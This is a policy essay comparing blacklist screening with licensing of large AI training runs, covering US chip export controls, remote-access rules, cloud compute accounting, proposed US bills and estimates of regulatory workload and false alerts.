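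### Licences to train and licences to release

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require a licence only for releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues explain that independent verification organisations would examine the model, instead of the government testing it directly.

An authority deciding whether to allow a model's release has much better evidence than one deciding whether to allow its training, because evaluators can test the finished model. Tests may still miss dangers nobody thought of. But refusing a run of 10^26 FLOP in advance saves the developer about $350 million in compute at 2023 prices, while refusing to allow the finished model's release could waste all of that money. Officials will probably find it harder to refuse release, especially if the evidence is doubtful.

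A release licence also comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the laboratory. For example, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier bill from Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, would have had a new office in the Commerce Department review certain models before deployment. The bill covered general-purpose models, and models specialised in areas such as biology or cyber security, if their developers trained them with more than 10^26 operations and people in the United States could use them.

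The 2024 bill therefore used training compute to determine which models it covered, but placed the review before deployment, which it defined as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. That definition does not cover an internal evaluation like OpenAI's in July, or the theft of a model that the developer never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this gap by also requiring tests before internal use, but the model would already exist by then.

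Officials in Washington already control access to finished models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's measures since April amount to a licensing regime, although the president's executive order of 2 June said it created no mandatory licensing. The order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's models came ten days later. In their letter, the senators called the administration's approach ad hoc and unpredictable, and warned that it gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download.

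The senators wrote in their letter that the government "cannot be passive". Their complaint supports a formal release licence, because developers and customers can plan around published conditions more easily than around individual orders. It is a weaker argument for training licences. The order to Anthropic did not stop any training, so a training licence would add a new restriction rather than formalise an existing one.

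### Where the refusal takes place

A training licence has to be checked somewhere. A provider could ask for it before signing a contract, the software that assigns jobs to machines could check it, or the chips could stop working without it.

The contract needs no new technology. Before a provider agreed to supply 30,000 linked chips for three months, it would ask for the licence and add a clause allowing it to cut off any unlicensed training at once. If the customer broke the clause, the provider could cut it off the same day, without waiting for a court that might award damages only after the customer had its model. The provider would need a reason to cut off a customer worth $350 million, and a legislature could supply one by making the fine for ignoring an unlicensed run larger than the customer's bill.

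Providers could also build the check into the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The scheduler would not assign more than a set number of linked chips without a valid licence number, and it would check the register again each day of the run. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended checking every access and were suspicious of systems that remember an old permission, because someone may have withdrawn it since. A mistaken withdrawal would be expensive but not ruinous. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a run stopped on day 40 can resume from the last copy when the authority corrects its error.

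A customer could get around the scheduler by renting whole machines and installing its own. But the provider would still have to connect those machines to each other, and could ask for the licence then. This check fails when the developer owns the data centre, because it would have to refuse its own job.

Offline licensing, one of the technical measures Al Ramiah and colleagues include, is meant to let the chip itself check for a licence without an internet connection. In a typical design, the manufacturer builds a counter and a public key into each chip. The key lets the chip verify the licensing authority's signature but not forge it. The authority signs a licence for one chip and a fixed amount of work, say 10^21 FLOP, which would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The chip verifies the signature, counts down as it works, and stops at zero until the owner loads a new licence.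 A serial number on each licence prevents the owner from using it twice.

A chip can measure only its own work. In a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a chip that spends the same 90 days answering users' questions can perform just as many. Because its operation count can't distinguish training from answering questions, a hospital would need fresh licences for its chips as well. A long failure at the licensing authority could then make the fail-safe default itself dangerous, by stopping the hospital's work along with everyone else's.

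Engineers could avoid much of this by limiting the connections between chips instead of the work each chip does. Al Ramiah and colleagues list fixed sets of chips as another possible measure. If chips could exchange data at full speed only within a small group, the hospital could use its group without renewing a licence, while a developer would need the authority's approval to link thousands of groups.

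A chip's owner can also take it apart and try to disable the lock, and the chips already in data centres were built without one. Tamper-resistant designs could make the lock harder to disable, and the number of chips without one would fall as owners replaced their hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware measures in particular are not all ready to use. Until they are, a government that wanted to refuse unlicensed runs would have to rely on providers' contracts and schedulers, and send inspectors to the developers that own their chips.

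## Mixed rules: exemptions, approved operators and advance notice

Few governments have adopted either a pure blacklist or pure default-deny licensing. Their rules for AI chips and models bar sales to some customers and allow sales to the rest, block large orders but not small ones, or let a developer go ahead once it has notified the authorities. The choice between a blacklist and a licence therefore looks like one of degree, and lawmakers mainly have to decide how many customers need permission and for how much compute.

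American export controls on AI chips are the best evidence for this view. Over about ten years, they expanded from a short list of names to a worldwide licence requirement, and were then partly scaled back.

### From named firms to a whole country

The Entity List is the oldest of these controls. In 2015, BIS added four Chinese institutions that built or ran supercomputers, so Intel needed a licence to sell them processors. Other Chinese buyers could generally still order the same chips. BIS has kept adding names since. In October 2023 it listed 13 entities, comprising two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a licence to supply them.

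A list of names works only if the seller can tell who will use the product. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer was under suspicion. Welch (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, attributes this to the difficulty of finding out who was using the chips there. Officials were mainly worried about military and intelligence services, but a seller can check a shipment's destination much more easily than its end user.

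The October 2023 revision kept the China-wide requirement, as the National Law Review noted, and addressed an obvious way to avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in another country. Quartz (2026) reports that an exporter now needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, or any of its subsidiaries, anywhere outside the United States. Sellers therefore have to trace a buyer's ultimate parent.

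### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to advanced AI chips sent "to any end user in any destination". It also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and the bureau thought some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country.

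The bureau could not have examined every order of AI chips. According to a discussion in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the rule's designers knew they were short of money and wanted to look closely at large shipments and large data centres, while leaving broad exemptions for small ones. The rule therefore spared most buyers close review in one of three ways.

Companies based in 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence.

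Small orders were also exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip handles:

TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each number has half the bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) stays the same. The yearly allowance was about 1,700 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer who used all of it both years could have had 3,400 chips by the second year.

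The remaining exemption was for validated operators, companies the government had vetted in advance. A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could apply once and then build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. It had to meet security standards and keep at least three quarters of its AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, with no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies from elsewhere could also apply, but only for one country at a time and with a limit on how much compute they could install.

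Like the bank charter described earlier, this status authorised an institution instead of a single transaction. It also had volume limits, which a charter normally lacks. A buyer who qualified for no exemption had to apply for a licence and share a national quota of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.

The default under the AI Diffusion Rule was refusal everywhere, yet the rule would hardly have affected a university in Chile ordering 200 chips. This supports the view that the choice is one of degree, because a worldwide licence requirement with generous enough exemptions can leave most customers as free as a blacklist would. The two still differ for a buyer that nobody has considered. An unknown company wanting 20,000 chips in a country outside the alliance would have had to wait for an answer under the rule, while a blacklist would have let it receive them.

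The rule took effect in January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well the exemptions worked. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and several US allies had protested against the rule.

The decision also left exporters unsure which of the older controls still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes this as an opening for Chinese companies' units abroad. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in weekend guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for those units. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

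### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these controls applied to whoever received the chips. But according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore still rent chips through the cloud, the gap that Heim and Egan had addressed in 2023.

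The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The Bureau also credits the National Security Council and the Treasury, which maintains sanctions lists that banks already use, with writing the rule.

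The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute (more than 12 million TPP) to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

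Suppose an operator in Chile orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so a seller who knows of the plan needs a licence before shipping. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by deliberately not asking.

The operator might split the Chinese company's chips between two sites, with 500 at each. If the sites are linked, the operator has to count them together, and the total is still 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Two unlinked sites would each have 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold.

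This part of the rule would not apply if a French company rented the same 1,000 chips, or if the Chinese company used them for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. The bureau thinks such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The duty can also arise after delivery. An operator that starts with European tenants needs a licence if it later lets a Chinese company take more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough, so a failure by officials to answer by that date has the same effect as a refusal. Data centres that continue without a licence risk restrictions on future exports to them.

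The same rule sets a much broader control for five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer there, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

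Suppliers seem to have reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. The paper also notes that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. An export rule applies to what leaves the country, so it may control rented chips in Chile more tightly than those in Texas, odd as that would be.

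### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12 million by an H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. The conversion to FLOP doesn't depend on the type of chip. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the total is

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

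A Chinese customer that stayed just under the limit could therefore perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is the threshold for the EU's notification duty. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it more than ten years. The limit is well below the size of a current frontier training run, which fits the bureau's stated aim of limiting the use of advanced models as well as their training.

TPP measures capacity, though, so like the limit on cluster speed described earlier, it does not track the size of a training run. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for one week is far above 12 million TPP but performs only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Another that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the limit but performs 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than fifty times as much. Capacity is easier for the operator to check than the size of a training run, because the operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a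 customer before any work begins and doesn't need to estimate utilisation.

### Refusal inside a blacklist

The current American controls combine the two defaults in several layers.

| Part of the controls | Who needs a licence | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Transactions with parties the government has named | A blacklist of persons |
| Sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies | Every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever outside the US it takes delivery | A blacklist of countries, with default-deny for the companies on the wrong side of it |
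| Chips for data centres that rent to those companies | The exporter or operator, above 12 million TPP | The same, with a size threshold and an exempt use |
| Chips sent to the five added countries | Every buyer except companies based in the United States | Default-deny, with one group approved in advance |

The remote-access control works like a blacklist for the market as a whole, because the operator can rent to anyone whose headquarters are not in a listed country. For a Chinese start-up it works like licensing, because above 12 million TPP the start-up depends on a licence that someone else has to apply for, even though nobody has accused it of anything. In one respect it is worse off than a firm wrongly placed on the Entity List, since it cannot get the restriction lifted by correcting a mistake about its conduct.

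The exemption for American companies in the five added countries is cruder than the old validated operator status, which required operators to show that their data centres were secure. A company qualifies for the exemption by having its headquarters in the United States, even if its security is poor, although the exporter still has to report the sale.

A licence can also require a blacklist check. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to send H200-class chips to China case by case (Federal Register, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the licence holder must identify and document the users further down the chain, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, which should screen out military and blacklisted users. The institute doubts that anyone can verify this reliably inside China. The mixed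 approach generally has this weakness, because approving exporters on condition that they screen their customers works only if they screen them well.

### Notice instead of permission

A government can also require developers or providers to report a large training run without making the run subject to approval. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must give notice within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose the risks that the law presumes. The developer can continue training in the meantime.

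After receiving a notice, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict its availability or order its withdrawal from the European market, but someone there has to read the notice and decide to act. On 32,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP passes the 10^25 threshold on its ninth day, so a developer that waited until then and took the full two weeks allowed would notify on day 23 of 90. A developer planning a run of that size knows much earlier that it will pass the threshold, and should notify earlier.

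In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers have the duty to report. Tim Fist, an AI policy researcher, explains in Welch that the draft rule had three main parts. American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report to the department when a foreign customer's order could result in training a large model with dangerous capabilities. A report would be due within 15 days and would include the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model from theft.

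Fist thought the plan was sound but saw that providers would have trouble applying it. The draft defined the relevant models partly by their capabilities and gave almost no technical threshold beyond "at least tens of billions of parameters". Since a provider usually can't see a model's parameters, Fist suggested using the compute thresholds in President Biden's executive order instead.

The proposal would also have let the department blacklist a particular foreign customer, or every customer in a country, by ordering providers to cut them off after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have up to 180 days to comply, and the restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it. A customer could complete two 90-day training runs before a provider had to act. The delay makes more sense for ordinary cloud services, where a sudden cut-off could disrupt many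 innocent users, than for stopping a training run.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and none is known to have followed. That order was the basis for the reports on training runs, but the identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump had signed in 2021, so a later administration could revive the checks without the reports.

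### When silence means consent

A waiting period is a middle option between notice and permission. The developer announces its plan and may begin if the authority doesn't object within a fixed time. Other fields use this routinely. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and may start 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. Companies planning a large merger must usually also wait 30 days, which the competition authorities can extend by demanding more documents.

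Under an advance-notice rule for compute, the provider would check that the developer had filed its notice at least 30 days earlier and that the authority had not objected. This would be no harder than looking up a licence. The wait need not cost the $115 million calculated earlier for a month of idle chips, because a developer can file the notice while engineers are still installing the hardware.

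When the authority is slow or short of staff, licensing holds up harmless runs, while a waiting period that treats silence as consent lets runs go ahead unexamined, including any dangerous ones. A government can bring a waiting period closer to licensing by lengthening it or making it easier to extend. If officials routinely object to every notice to gain time, developers in effect face a licensing system.

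The choice between blacklist screening and default-deny licensing is only partly one of degree. Lawmakers can adjust the thresholds, exemptions and waiting times, but they still have to decide whether a training run may proceed if the regulator hasn't ruled by the deadline. For the largest runs, where a mistake in either direction has serious consequences, that decision matters more than most of the exemptions.

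### Three American proposals

The latest American proposals combine notice, testing and a power to block. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, or face civil penalties. The government could stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

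The emergency power keeps permission as the default, because officials must find a danger before they can use it. Other parts of the draft are stricter. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The limits on development inputs described earlier could also make a developer give up a large run even if nobody had found a problem with its model. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, so even if the draft passed quickly, the next few generations of models would be largely unaffected.

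Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less strict. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The government would therefore have to rely mainly on its power to block models. Developers would have no federal standard for judging in advance whether a model was safe enough, and the regulator would have to make the case against each model largely from the evaluations.

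In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes intervening earlier, through mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Anthropic's draft bill would instead have the government go to court to block a model. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and the power to block a risky run would let other runs continue.

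Amodei also wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they let a much stronger model help build its successor. Unlike the power to block, this delay would apply even if no official had found a danger, and it would give evaluators time to examine the model before it influenced the next one. A compute provider could do little to enforce the delay, because the bill for 30,000 chips looks the same whether people or an AI model wrote the training code. The evaluators inside the laboratory would have to notice if the developer started early.

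## How many checks each rule needs

Licensing requires someone to find the few developers planning very large training runs, and then decide which of them should get a licence. If we count only those few developers, licensing seems to need far fewer checks than a blacklist, which applies to every customer.

### A million customers and forty runs

Suppose a large cloud company has 1,000,000 customers and must screen them against a blacklist of 20,000 names. The main American sanctions list has well over 10,000 entries, many with several aliases, so 20,000 names is a realistic size. In the first screening, the software compares every customer with every name:

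1,000,000 customers × 20,000 names = 2 × 10^10 comparisons

If the government then adds 50 names, the provider makes another 5 × 10^7 comparisons.

Suppose the government instead requires a licence for each training run above 10^25 FLOP. Of the million customers, 200 rent enough chips to reach that total. Together they carry out 40 such runs a year, so the provider verifies 40 licences.

The first screening alone involves 500 million times as many checks as that, but the ratio is a poor measure of the work involved. A computer that makes a million comparisons a second finishes the first screening in under six hours and checks the 50 new names in less than a minute. Looking up a licence in an online register is also quick. Far more effort goes into reviewing alerts under a blacklist, and into measuring customers' compute use and assessing applications under licensing.

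### Checking customers instead of payments

The number of alerts a blacklist produces depends on what the software checks. Many European banks used to screen the payer and payee of every payment. An instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review an alert, so the banks rejected any instant payment that raised one. The large majority of these alerts were false.

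The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), usually called the Instant Payments Regulation, ended this practice for instant payments in euros. Since January 2025, banks have had to check their own customers against the EU's asset freezes at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the freezes. They may not check the payer or payee again while a payment is under way.

Suppose a bank has a million customers who each send two instant payments a day, and one customer in a thousand has a name similar to one on the blacklist. If the bank screens every payment, those 1,000 customers set off 2,000 alerts a day, or 730,000 a year. If it screens customers instead, its reviewers clear 1,000 alerts and presumably don't need to recheck a customer until that customer's details or the list changes.

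The default is the same in both cases, since the bank serves everyone who isn't listed. The number of alerts falls because the bank checks people instead of payments. In practice the drop is smaller, because the Regulation covers only EU asset freezes and a bank may still check each payment against other sanctions, such as American ones, or for signs of money laundering.

The number of licences likewise depends on whether the authority licenses developers or single runs. The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers, and OpenAI made eight of them. Licensing each run would have required at least 33 licences, compared with 12 for licensing developers. However, a licensed developer could then start a much larger run without a new assessment.

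### Adding up a customer's compute

The provider has to track its customers' compute use to learn which 40 runs need a licence. This is called compute accounting.

1. The provider reads from its billing records how many chips of each type an account used that day, and for how long.
2. It converts the chip-hours into FLOP, using the speed of the chips and an assumed utilisation.
3. It adds together all the accounts that belong to the same owner.
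4. It adds the day's figure to the owner's running total and compares the total with the threshold.

Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data on hardware use would probably let providers measure compute in this way. For most customers the number of chips is enough. Even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 150 H100s could not reach 10^25 FLOP in a year:

150 × 2 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

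The provider can therefore set aside any owner with no more than 150 H100s in total, which leaves 200 owners in the example. Since newer chips are faster, it would make more sense to state the cut-off in TPP, as about 2.4 million.

Finding the owner is harder because a large company may have separate accounts for its subsidiaries and research teams. Ten accounts with 100 chips each would all fall below the cut-off, and some developers might split their accounts for this reason. Comparing every customer with every other customer to find common owners would take about 5 × 10^11 comparisons, 25 times as many as the first screening against the blacklist.

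The provider can skip customers who rent no AI chips. If 10,000 customers remain, it needs only 5 × 10^7 comparisons, the same number as 50 new names on the blacklist would require. But it still has to establish who owns each of them, which means 250 ownership checks for every licence it verifies.

A check made when the customer places an order can also go out of date. A customer that orders 1,000 H100s for 200 days will perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so it doesn't need a licence. If it keeps extending the order, it passes 10^25 FLOP after about 289 days and needs one. Rechecking 40 licensed runs of 90 days each once a day adds 3,600 checks a year, which is still very little for software.

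No provider can see what a customer uses elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same problem with its exemption for small orders, because the yearly allowance covered a buyer's combined purchases from all exporters, counted at the level of its ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have required each exporter to get a statement from the buyer that it had not reached the limit, and to notify the bureau before shipping 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Buyers would have had to report reaching the limit. A licensing authority could collect training totals in much the same way, but it would have to rely on developers' own reports for many of the small orders.

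The provider needs this accounting because the rule has a threshold. A blacklist with a compute threshold, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would require the same running totals.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers can't currently verify what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular test on the model, so the authority would have to confirm such licence conditions with the developer. Providers may also struggle to tell training from other heavy use of the same chips.

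### Assessing the applications

The default makes more difference to the government's work. Under licensing, officials have to assess every application, including those from developers nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

The official estimates for the AI Diffusion Rule make the workload look small. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add 800 submissions, with each licence application taking 29.6 minutes and each filing under one of the exemptions taking 1.5 hours. At those rates, 800 licence applications would have taken 395 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's work, and 800 exemption filings would have taken 1,200 hours.

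However, these estimates cover only the applicants' paperwork, not the time officials need to reach a decision. An application to export chips is also simpler than a plan to train a frontier model. A diligent authority would want to know how the developer would protect the model from theft, how it would test the model during training, and what would make it stop training.

If five experts spend six weeks on each application, each one takes 1,200 hours, the same as all 800 export submissions at the slower rate. Forty applications would then take 48,000 hours, or a year's work for about 27 people. At ten minutes per alert, reviewers could check 288,000 blacklist alerts in the same time. So unless more than about 29% of the million customers set off an alert each year, licensing would take more human work than screening, even though it involves far fewer cases.

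The comparison changes if it includes the work of compiling the blacklist. If investigating each of the 50 new names also took 1,200 hours, the list-keeper would need 60,000 hours, more than the licensing authority would. Both totals are estimates, and the real ones could be several times higher or lower. From these estimates, it isn't clear that licensing would take more government staff time, as long as the number of applications stays in the dozens.

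Refused developers may apply again, which would add to the number of checks. The European Commission says that, under the EU AI Act, a developer can ask it to reconsider a decision that a model poses systemic risk, but only after six months and with new evidence. A licensing authority could limit repeat applications in the same way. But six months is a long wait for a developer whose training run lasts three months, so the authority would probably come under pressure to allow a faster appeal.

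### How many runs would need a licence

The best-known forecast of how many models will pass the legal thresholds is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Kumar and Manning assumed that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They also assumed that developers would divide this training compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

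The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's list, which covers releases up to mid-2025, offers a partial test of Kumar and Manning's figures. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with 34 at the midpoint between Kumar and Manning's figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025. It also estimated that two models had passed 10^26 FLOP, although it called one of those estimates speculative.

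The close match is partly luck, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and it often had to estimate compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated that the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

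Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It forecasts more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement isn't independent support.

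Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 40 during 2027, so the invented provider, with 40 such runs a year, would host about as many as they forecast for the whole world. But they counted only notable models that developers release, and a run that fails or produces a model for the developer's own use would need a licence too. Epoch AI also counts two models as one if a developer makes the second by further training the first, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. A licensing authority might treat them separately.

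Kumar and Manning warn that such growth could strain governments' ability to enforce their rules. Their median forecast is an increase of 48 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. Assessing them at 1,200 hours each would require 32 people. An increase of 105 models, near the top of their range, would require 70. Most national regulators are much larger than that, so the number of applications probably wouldn't overwhelm a licensing authority by itself. The authority might have more trouble recruiting 70 people who understand frontier training and are willing to work for a regulator instead of a developer.

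### How fast the threshold has to move

An authority could keep its workload steady by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Fifteen applications would occupy about ten people. Erben and colleagues also recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing the thresholds regularly.

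In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. To keep pace, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 4.6 × 10^26 after one year and 2.1 × 10^27 after two. If legislators revised it only every two years, it would be too low by a factor of 21 by each revision, and many more developers would have to apply than the authority had planned for.

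Training compute may be growing more slowly than the trend of 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. David Sacks said in November 2026 that leading models now take roughly 10^27. If so, the largest runs have little more than doubled in 21 months, whereas the trend would have multiplied them by 14. That comparison is weak, because Sacks was giving a round number and Grok-3 was far larger than most models of its time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew at that rate, a threshold left unchanged for two years would be about six times too low.

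Raising the threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how far ahead of other models it is. If a run of 10^26 FLOP can produce a dangerous model in 2026, a run of the same size will probably produce a more dangerous one in 2028, because training methods improve. An authority that had raised its threshold to 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then would have kept its workload steady, but it would no longer check some of the runs that originally worried it.

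Better data would settle much of the argument about how many checks each rule needs. Cloud companies already know roughly how many customers rent more than 150 H100s, and could work out how many pass 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in a year. They could publish these counts without naming anyone. The European Union similarly requires banks to report every year what share of instant payments they rejected because of asset freezes. The European Commission must use such evidence to review the banks' new checks by October 2028.

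If the largest providers reported a few dozen customers above the threshold, and the number barely changed from year to year, the case for licensing would be much stronger on this point. A count in the thousands would mean the threshold was too low or the authority needed far more staff. The government would still have to ask for figures from developers that own their data centres.

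## Who is wrongly stopped, and at what cost

Blacklist screening stops thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, usually for a few hours or days. Licensing would stop far fewer innocent customers, but each could lose millions of dollars.

### Why most blacklist alerts are false

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of forbidden cases among all the cases checked. Suppose 5 of the invented provider's 1,000,000 customers are on the blacklist. The software catches 90% of listed customers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. On average, it raises 4.5 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so the share of correct alerts is

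4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.09%

Reviewers would clear about 1,100 innocent customers for every listed one they found.

Under licensing, the provider examines only the 200 customers who rent enough chips for a run above the threshold. Suppose 40 of them are carrying out such runs, 38 with a licence and 2 without, while the other 160 use their chips for something else. If the provider detects 90% of the unlicensed runs and mistakes 5% of the 160 other customers for unlicensed developers, it raises 1.8 correct alerts and 8 false ones:

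1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 8) ≈ 18%

An alert from the check on large customers is about 200 times as likely to be correct as one from the blacklist, even though the check wrongly flags lawful customers at ten times the rate. This is because 1% of large customers are breaking the rule, compared with 0.0005% of all customers.

The improvement comes from the size threshold, though, not from refusing by default. A provider could also apply the blacklist only to its 200 largest customers, much as Heim and Egan proposed. The table's middle column assumes that one of those 200 is listed.

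| | Blacklist, all customers | Blacklist, large customers only | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Forbidden cases | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct alerts | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 1 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.09% | 47% | 18% |

With the threshold, the blacklist produces fewer false alerts than licensing. But the provider would serve the four listed customers whose orders fall below the threshold, and it would have no reason to stop the two unlicensed runs unless their developers were on the list.

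### How often banks flag the wrong customer

Banks rarely publish their false-alert rates. Some of the best evidence comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has assessed more than 150 firms' sanctions controls since February 2022. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms that reported screening their customers had found no true customer match since 2022. Every customer alert at those firms was therefore either false or wrongly dismissed.

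The FCA also ran test names through firms' screening systems. When a name matched the UK sanctions list exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right party. With small changes in spelling, the figure fell to 75%. These were test cases, so the results don't measure how many alerts are correct in live screening, where listed customers are extremely rare.

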